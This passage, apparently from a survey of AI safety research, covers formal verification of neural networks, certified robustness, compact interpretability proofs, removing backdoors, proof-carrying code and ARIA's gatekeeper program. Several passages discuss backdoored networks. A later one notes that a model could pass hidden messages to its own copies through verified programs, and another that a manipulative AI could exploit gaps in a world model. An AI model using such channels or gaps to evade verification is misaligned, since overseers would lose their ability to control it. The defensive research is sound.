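Here F is the classifier, x is one photo, and ε is the largest change the certificate allows. Some researchers measure a change by the largest difference in any single pixel value. Others square the differences in all the pixel values, add them up and take the square root.

Testing could not establish this because there are too many variants to check. A photo from ImageNet, a standard test collection, typically enters a network as 150,528 numbers. Changing each by at most one brightness level gives 3¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ variants, a figure with more than 70,000 digits. A certificate covers all of them, but each photo needs its own, and the certified label could still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's label is correct and provably stays the same after any allowed change.

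### Splitting a network into cases

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1, feeds x to one ReLU and −x to another, and adds the results. We want to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so adding the two maximums shows only that the total is at most 2. Splitting the problem into two cases gives a tighter bound. If x is positive, the second unit outputs 0 and the total is x. If x is negative, the first outputs 0 and the total is −x. The total is therefore never more than 1.

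Each ReLU can double the number of cases a proof must check, so a network with n ReLUs may require checking 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Ruling out every violation may therefore take exponential time. Adding a ReLU can double the defender's work, whereas adding a bit to an encryption key doubles the attacker's.

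Katz and colleagues' algorithm can avoid the worst case because it splits a unit into cases only when it has to, and many units never need splitting. They tested it on 45 prototype networks for a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so splitting all of them would produce about 10⁹⁰ cases. They proved, for example, that a network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

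These proofs are more like seL4's than an image certificate is. The networks have only five inputs, such as the aircraft's speeds and courses, so one theorem can cover a range of situations rather than only the inputs close to one example.

### How large a network the tools can handle

The original collision-avoidance proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines quick estimates with case splitting on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition. The table shows some of its results.

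| Network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The VGG-16 result is impressive, but each of its 18 questions was about changing the pixels of one chosen image, sometimes only a single pixel. A network's type, as well as its size, affects how hard it is to prove things about it. Transformers, the type behind today's language models, contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers, and the winner left 77 of the 200 questions unanswered. Llama 3.3 70B, the language model in the auditing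 games, has nearly a million times as many parameters as those vision transformers.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other networks. The transformer task may also fail to expose unsound verifiers, its designers warn. They removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" might go undetected.

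These verifiers are part of the trusted base, and eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. The winner gave one such answer, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had created it with Claude Code in two months. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, while computers round numbers. In earlier years, the rules allowed small violations of a specification, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The organizers tightened the rules in 2026. They eventually want every claim that a property holds to come with a proof that another program can check, as in Lean.

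Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. One network trained this way labeled 83.5 percent of small test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0 percent for changes of up to two brightness levels per number. A wider version labeled 85.4 percent correctly, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3 percent. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3 percent of images for the wider network, compared with 6.6 percent for the narrower one, so the wider network may be just as robust but harder to verify. For changes of up to eight levels, the narrower design's ordinary accuracy fell to 57.2 percent and its certified accuracy to 35.5 percent.

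### Adding noise to get a guarantee

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it avoids splitting cases. A program makes many copies of a photo, adds random noise to each, asks the network to label them all, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Suppose there are two possible labels and the network labels 99 percent of the noisy copies "cat". Altering the photo shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount, and the attack succeeds once fewer than half are labeled "cat". The attack is easiest when the boundary between the labels is flat and perpendicular to the shift. Because 99 percent of the original copies are on the "cat" side, such a boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations of the noise (2.33σ) from the original photo. At least half the copies stay on the "cat" side until the altered photo reaches the boundary,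 so the attacker has to move the photo by at least 2.33σ, whatever the boundary's shape.

Cohen and colleagues proved the general version. The label cannot change within the radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is the probability of the most common label, p_B is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16. They also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

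The formula assumes nothing about the network, so it works for networks of any size. But developers have to estimate p_A by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies are all classified as "cat", they can be 99.9 percent confident that p_A is at least 0.9931, because a lower value would produce that result less than once in 1,000 tries. With σ = 0.5, that guarantees a radius of 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies are classified as "cat", the radius rises to 1.91. The defender does 100 times the work for a radius about 55 percent larger, whereas lengthening an encryption key adds much more protection for the extra work.

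More noise also increases the radius but makes the picture harder to recognize. This table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, using the best noise level they found for each radius.

| Radius | Noise level σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A radius of 1.0 is enough to turn one black pixel white, or to change 1,000 pixels by eight brightness levels each. A change of this size spread evenly over the whole photo shifts each pixel value by less than one level. A sticker on a traffic sign can easily exceed this radius.

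### Better certificates since 2019

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71 percent, from 49 percent in Cohen and colleagues' work. This was 14 points above the best earlier result by any method. They cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use, before giving it to an ordinary classifier. The cleaned photos differ somewhat from those the classifier learned from. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier on the most confusing of these differences and reported a new record.

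*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method that certifies images nearly ten times faster than ordinary smoothing. It assumes the network is approximately linear near each image, which Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't require. Some of the higher accuracy figures it reports are for a different measure of distance, the sum of all the changes, so they are not comparable with the ones above.

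Another approach limits how fast a network's output can change. If the output changes at most K times as fast as the input, and the score for "cat" is m above the point where the label would switch, no input change smaller than m/K can switch it. Developers can calculate an upper bound on K by multiplying the limits for each layer, but the product is often far above the true value. Fifty layers that each stretch differences by up to 10 percent give a bound of about 117, so the proof covers only input changes smaller than m/117.

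*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building a network from layers that never increase the difference between two inputs, so K is 1. Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters, while LipNeXt networks have one to two billion and still improve as they grow. Their certificates are also certain, whereas those from smoothing have a small chance of error because they rely on sampling.

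Like the designers of seL4, Hu and colleagues got a proof by changing what they built. They left out attention, the operation that language models use to relate words to one another, because nobody has a simple way to limit how much it amplifies differences between inputs. So although their network has a billion parameters, it is little evidence that the same method would work on a language model of that size.

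### Shorter proofs from a better explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain, in terms people can follow, the internal steps a network uses to compute its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such explanations to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and about 8,300 parameters, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

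The researchers found that the network gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copies the number that gets the most. There are only 64⁴ possible lists, or about 17 million, so they could also run the network on every one. The table compares this exhaustive check with two proofs that use the explanation.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
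|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check the network's parts separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention works | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computing than the first. It uses only lists with at most three different numbers, then shows that the results also cover the rest. The difference grows quickly with longer lists. Going from four numbers to ten would multiply the number of lists by about 70 billion, but the second proof's computing by only about six.

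The network is 99.9 percent accurate, but a shorter proof guarantees less accuracy because the explanation it relies on is incomplete. Each part of the network also has small effects that nobody has explained, and a proof must allow for the worst way they could combine. If 100 parts each add an unexplained error of 1 in a random direction, the total is typically about 10, but a proof must allow for 100 unless the directions are known to be random. Gross and colleagues identify these accumulating errors as a key obstacle. More faithful explanations gave them better guarantees for the same length of proof.

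An average can also hide failures that an attacker could exploit. A guarantee of 95.3 percent accuracy allows the network to be wrong on nearly 800,000 lists, and an attacker needs to find only one. A robustness certificate, by contrast, rules out every failure near one input but does not cover inputs farther away.

Later researchers applied the method to networks that learned modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) and related operations. More detailed explanations again gave better guarantees, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge explanations. But people still wrote these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the main bottleneck for larger models. It proposes using crosscoders, which break a network's internal numbers into features people may be able to interpret, but does not yet include a proof made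 that way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still finds a clear gap between explaining a model and guaranteeing its safety.

### What nobody can yet specify

Faster verifiers and better explanations would not be enough to prove that a language model is honest, because nobody has formally defined "this model does not deceive its users". By contrast, "similar images get the same label" can be written in one line of mathematics, and the rules for collision avoidance refer to distances and directions. Gross and colleagues' method can bound any measure of performance, provided someone has defined it formally. A formal definition of deception would have to specify what the model believes, what a user will conclude from an answer, and when the difference counts as deception. Researchers who build lie detectors have trouble establishing what a model believes, even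 when they trained it themselves.

One task in the 2026 competition comes close enough to show the difficulty. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks. To help chatbots comply, researchers trained a small network to recognize the question. They trained another to recognize medical queries. They took example sentences, wrote variants with typing errors, different words or new phrasing, and used a language model to turn each variant into 30 numbers. For each original sentence, they found the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all its variants. The specification requires the network to classify every point in the box correctly.

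Ladner and colleagues report that the two best tools settled all 1,080 of these questions, proving 418 boxes safe and finding a misclassified point in each of the other 662. But a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and a misclassified point inside the box may not match any sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers. Even a perfect result would show only that the network recognizes the question, not that the chatbot answers it truthfully.

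*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists both parts of the problem as unsolved: whether proofs about toy models can scale to the most advanced systems, and how to rigorously verify claims about a model's values and goals. Some researchers would therefore rather prove things about a model's outputs, such as the programs it writes, than about the network itself.

### Removing a flaw without finding it

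Defenders could also inspect a finished network for flaws, but an attacker can use the mathematics behind encryption to hide one so well that no practical inspection would find it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show that a defender can sometimes remove such a flaw without finding it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

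They imagine a tax agency that buys a network to flag fraudulent returns. The network is accurate on average, but the seller has planted a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes it approve certain returns. The seller might keep a secret list of favored people, or charge cheats for a tiny change to the address on their return that makes the network approve it.

The defense builds on a method from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by some large number, and gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u, y − u, and then the sum of the two results, which should equal x + y because u cancels out. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time (0.85³ ≈ 0.61). If the user repeats this with new random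 numbers and takes the most common result, it is almost certainly right, even if the program always gets x + y wrong when asked directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues adapted this to networks that predict a number. Suppose a home's true value is $2,000 per square meter plus $10,000, and a backdoor makes the network value a 100-square-meter home at $50,000. To avoid the rigged answer, the defender asks only about two other homes, chosen at random. If the network values one of 60 square meters at $130,000 and one of 140 at $290,000, a straight line through those two answers gives the 100-square-meter home's true value, $210,000.

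Real homes have many features, so the defender picks two random points on a line with the home in question, chosen so that each point, taken alone, looks like a random home. The attacker can't predict where the defender will look, and a network that is accurate on average will usually be correct at those points. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. The attacker's chance of success falls exponentially with the number of repetitions, so the defender has a security parameter again. The number of questions doesn't depend on the number of features, whereas learning the rule from scratch would take more examples for each added feature.

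Randomized smoothing would not help here, because it samples points close to the original. The seller can corrupt the network's answers throughout that neighborhood without noticeably lowering its average accuracy, and smoothing could then produce a valid certificate for the wrong answer.

The theorem for straight-line rules depends on these conditions:

- **The network is accurate on average.** The defender can test this cheaply on a random sample with known answers.
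- **Inputs are spread evenly over a known region.** The region must also have no gaps or dents, so that the line stays inside it.
- **The true answers are close to a straight-line rule.** The defender may have to take this on trust. It is an assumption about the world, which the attacker does not control, and not about the network.

The method also magnifies small errors. With 100 features, the basic version requires the network's typical answers to be accurate to within 1/2,000 of the error the user will accept. Within that margin, the attacker can still choose the answer. An improved version limits the magnification and prevents the attacker from pushing answers in one direction on average, but it assumes that any noise in the true answers is harmless.

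Goldwasser and colleagues also proved similar results for polynomials, where errors grow much faster as the degree rises, and for yes-or-no rules, such as short decision trees, that depend mainly on a few strong patterns. For the yes-or-no rules, the defender uses the suspect network only to find the patterns, then measures their strength on trusted data and builds a new network. Any accurate network would reveal the same patterns, so the new network is essentially the same whether or not the old one had a backdoor.

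The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real systems. The main obstacle to applying them to a language model is the assumption about the true answers. A home's value can be worked out from the values of two random homes because all three follow one simple rule. Nobody knows a comparable rule for using a model's answers about random other plans to work out whether a research plan is safe.

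## Guaranteed safe AI: requiring a proof of what an AI system produces

Nobody knows how to prove that a language model is honest, but people can sometimes prove that a program it wrote is correct. Some researchers therefore suggest accepting a model's work only when it comes with a proof, without trying to prove anything about the model itself. The method dates from the 1990s, when it was applied to code from untrusted human programmers.

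### Programs that come with a proof

Some operating systems let users add code to the kernel, where a mistake can damage everything on the machine. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed proof-carrying code as a safe way to do this. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy that specifies what added code may do. The code's supplier proves that a program obeys the policy and sends the proof with the program. The kernel checks the proof once and can then run the program at full speed.

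In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user. An entry consists of a tag and, eight bytes later, some data. Users may read both parts of their own entry, but they may change the data only if the tag is not zero. One user supplies a program that adds 1 to the data. In simplified form, it has four steps:

1. Read the tag and the data.
2. Add 1 to the data.
3. Stop if the tag is zero.
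4. Write the new data back to the table.

If the entry starts at address r, the kernel works backward through the program to find a condition that makes every step safe:

r and r + 8 are readable, and if the tag is not zero, r + 8 is writable.

The policy grants exactly these permissions, so the proof is short. If the supplier left out step 3, the condition would be that r + 8 is always writable, which nobody could prove because it doesn't follow from the policy. Attaching the old proof wouldn't help, because the kernel derives the condition from the program it received.

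The checker, which is about five pages long, took 1.4 milliseconds to check this proof. As Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the receiver has to trust only the checker and the policy, not the supplier.

Necula and Lee also tested four packet filters, small programs that pick out network traffic of interest. Their software usually took 5 to 10 seconds to find each proof, and the kernel took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check it. The usual alternative was to check every memory access while the filter ran, which made filters about ten times slower. For one filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on their network. But the filters had no loops, which make proofs harder, and the policy mainly covered memory access, so a filter that picked the wrong packets would still have passed.

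Turing's theorem doesn't make such guarantees impossible, because the kernel can reject any program that lacks a valid proof, even a harmless one.

### Letting AI systems write the proofs

The supplier's work used to be the main obstacle, as it was for seL4, but AI provers such as CryptoProver have cut it to hours in some cases. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* (2026), by the verification company Galois, argues that AI can now make proofs practical for critical software in general. Its main evidence is AI's recent success in mathematics.

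*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes in more detail what AI can do with production code. The researchers worked on cryptographic software that lets one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. They used translation tools to turn the Rust code into Lean and stated theorems about it. They proved some of the theorems themselves and gave others to two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph. Lean's kernel checked every proof.

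Their main example is a function that decides how much to shrink a problem in the next round of a calculation. They stated six theorems about it, and in February 2026 Aleph proved two of them on consecutive days. Those two are that the result never exceeds a set maximum and that it never overshoots the final target. The other four were still unproved in May. The researchers don't report that Aleph tried those four and failed, so two out of six isn't its success rate. They also cite its score of 99.4 percent on PutnamBench, a collection of competition mathematics problems, but these come with the theorem already stated. They give no costs for the proofs.

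A function that always returned zero would satisfy both theorems, even though it would never shrink the problem. The second theorem, as printed, covers only the case in which no further input is due before the target. This restriction appears only in the Lean statement, since the English description is more general.

The provers did well at following a program's branches and at simple arithmetic. People still had to choose the specifications and find the loop invariants, the facts that stay true each time the loop repeats. They also had to prove that one function matched its mathematical definition, which required picking the right theorems from Lean's library. When the translation tools could not handle a piece of code, the researchers wrote a simpler version and verified that instead. Someone then has to check that the simpler version matches the code people run.

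This division of labor fits Wei's argument about which tasks AI learns fastest. So far, AI has reduced the work of producing proofs more than the work of producing specifications.

### From programs to actions in the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) extends the idea from programs to anything an AI system might do, such as steering a car or designing a molecule. In the strictest version, a verifier must approve every output before it takes effect. The approach requires three components, each of which can be weak or strong.

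| Component | What it must supply | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | What could happen as a result of an output | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A model proved to agree with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Which results are acceptable | Judges' general impressions | A formal statement of everything people might want |
| Verifier | A proof that the output meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the chance that it doesn't | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

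The world model for translating a program from C to Rust only has to cover the program's inputs and what an attacker can do. For an AI system that diagnoses diseases, Dalrymple and colleagues call for a model of the human body.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that modeling the world may still be easier than explaining the network, because the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the co-authors, had proposed a more ambitious approach in 2023. They wanted to start with chips and sensors proved to meet their specifications, build larger systems from them, and replace neural networks with verified code where possible. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a simple example in which software turned a network that had learned addition into a Python program. A verification tool then proved that the program adds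 any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data.

A guarantee about the world is only as good as the world model. Suppose the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step. If a plan is proved safe for n steps, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that it will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, that is 99 percent for 10 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000. They therefore suggest approving plans for short periods, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a simpler backup system ready.

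The formula is too optimistic if the AI system's own search makes errors more likely. A world model might be wrong about one ordinary plan in 10,000, but a system that tries many plans and keeps the one with the best score may pick one that the model misjudges. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem for specifications, where a rough measure of harm can stop tracking harm once a system optimizes against it. The same problem applies to the world model, just as a rare bug in Lean matters more when a prover searches for anything the kernel will accept.

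Research on world models is not close to ruling this out. Yu's review of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through its memory, planning or later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that learn from experience and still permit formal proofs, but presents this as a vision supported by early results.

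### How ARIA's program has changed

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a program that Dalrymple started in 2024 and that runs until 2027. The program originally aimed to show that AI could run critical systems, such as energy grids, under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

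In late 2025 ARIA abandoned its plan to fund specialized AI systems for the program. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for modeling and proof, canceled a second round of projects on physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, gives another reason for the change in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's new thesis from May 2026: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She now wants the program to make society more resilient to AI.

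According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the tools are still being built and tested. ARIA is also putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Work on physical systems is less advanced. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now developing tools with companies.

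The program has therefore not yet shown whether a gatekeeper can work outside software. ARIA said the program changed direction because of the pace of AI and the politics, so the change isn't evidence that a gatekeeper can't work there.

### Software

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. This objection matters least for software, because a program consists of symbols with exact rules. The hardware and any unproved code can still fail, as they have in other verified systems, but the verifier doesn't need to predict what people or living cells will do.

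Critics of the larger proposal tend to welcome verified software. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to produce such software but says it is "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety". One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the broader claims "risible", while another thinks the plan is worth saving for its contribution to software security.

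Replacing old software safely is harder than writing new software, because old software often has no specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI infer what the old program was meant to do and write a verified replacement. If the AI mistakes a bug for intended behavior, it will include the bug in the specification, and the replacement will be verified to reproduce it.

A proof also doesn't rule out hidden messages. Necula and Lee's kernel would usually accept the same program with its data in different registers, so a supplier could encode a message in the choice of registers. Proving that an AI model's programs are safe to run therefore wouldn't stop the model from using them to pass messages to other copies of itself.

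### Closed engineering systems

Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check the landing software for internal bugs, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. By Dickson's figures, about half of past Mars missions failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so about 40 percent of missions would still fail with perfect software.

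Ammann argued in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be useful without being exact. It has to include everything that could really happen, but it may also include things that couldn't. Engineers call this a sound overapproximation. Such a model can be used to prove that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, for example, without predicting the temperature.

Suppose an AI system drives a car at 20 meters per second toward a stationary obstacle. Every half second, a verifier lets the car keep its speed for the next half second only if a simple backup system could still stop it in time afterward. The car covers 10 meters in that half second, and braking at *a* meters per second squared then takes 20²/(2*a*) meters.

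| Weakest braking the model allows for | Distance needed to continue |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s², on a dry road | 50 m |
| 4 m/s², on a wet road | 60 m |
| 1 m/s², on ice | 210 m |

The verifier doesn't need to understand the AI driver, and it needs to check only the next half second before the brakes take over. Ammann describes designs of this kind. With a more cautious model, the car must keep a greater distance. If the model leaves out ice, the proof doesn't cover icy roads, but if it always allows for ice, the car can hardly drive in traffic.

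This approach is promising where engineers control the surroundings, as on a railway or in a factory. An open road is harder, because engineers can't guarantee that another driver won't hit the car. Dickson notes that verification helps with parts of self-driving cars but that no maker can prove its cars will never crash. Ammann argues that a proved limit on the chance of failure would still be valuable. That is reasonable if the model includes the situations that cause most accidents.

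### Biology and human affairs

The proposal is weakest where nobody can say what the world model should contain. Dickson considers a machine that makes DNA to order and must have a proof that each sequence is harmless. That proof would need a model of what the sequence could do in a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a new virus might take years to do its damage. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that such a model would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

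A reader of Dickson's essay replied that nobody needs to simulate a body to build a machine that refuses to make certain known pathogens. The reader is right, and a list of forbidden sequences is a workable specification, but such a list would not stop an AI system from designing a new pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose the broader task of rejecting any sequence that people could use to make substances harmful to health, so Dickson was criticizing something they had actually proposed.

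Human behavior raises the same difficulty as the icy road. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could include a set of possible reactions instead of predicting what a person will do. But almost any advice could lead someone to do something harmful, so if the model included every reaction, almost no advice could be proved safe. A narrower model might leave out the reaction that a manipulative AI system was trying to produce. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology, or even specify that an AI system must not exploit it.

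Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. That avoids modeling the user, but the verifier would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs, which researchers don't have.

They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible, since the system would need one. But such a system could succeed with a model that is accurate only about its own plan and that no person could interpret. The verifier needs a model that people can trust for every plan it might approve.
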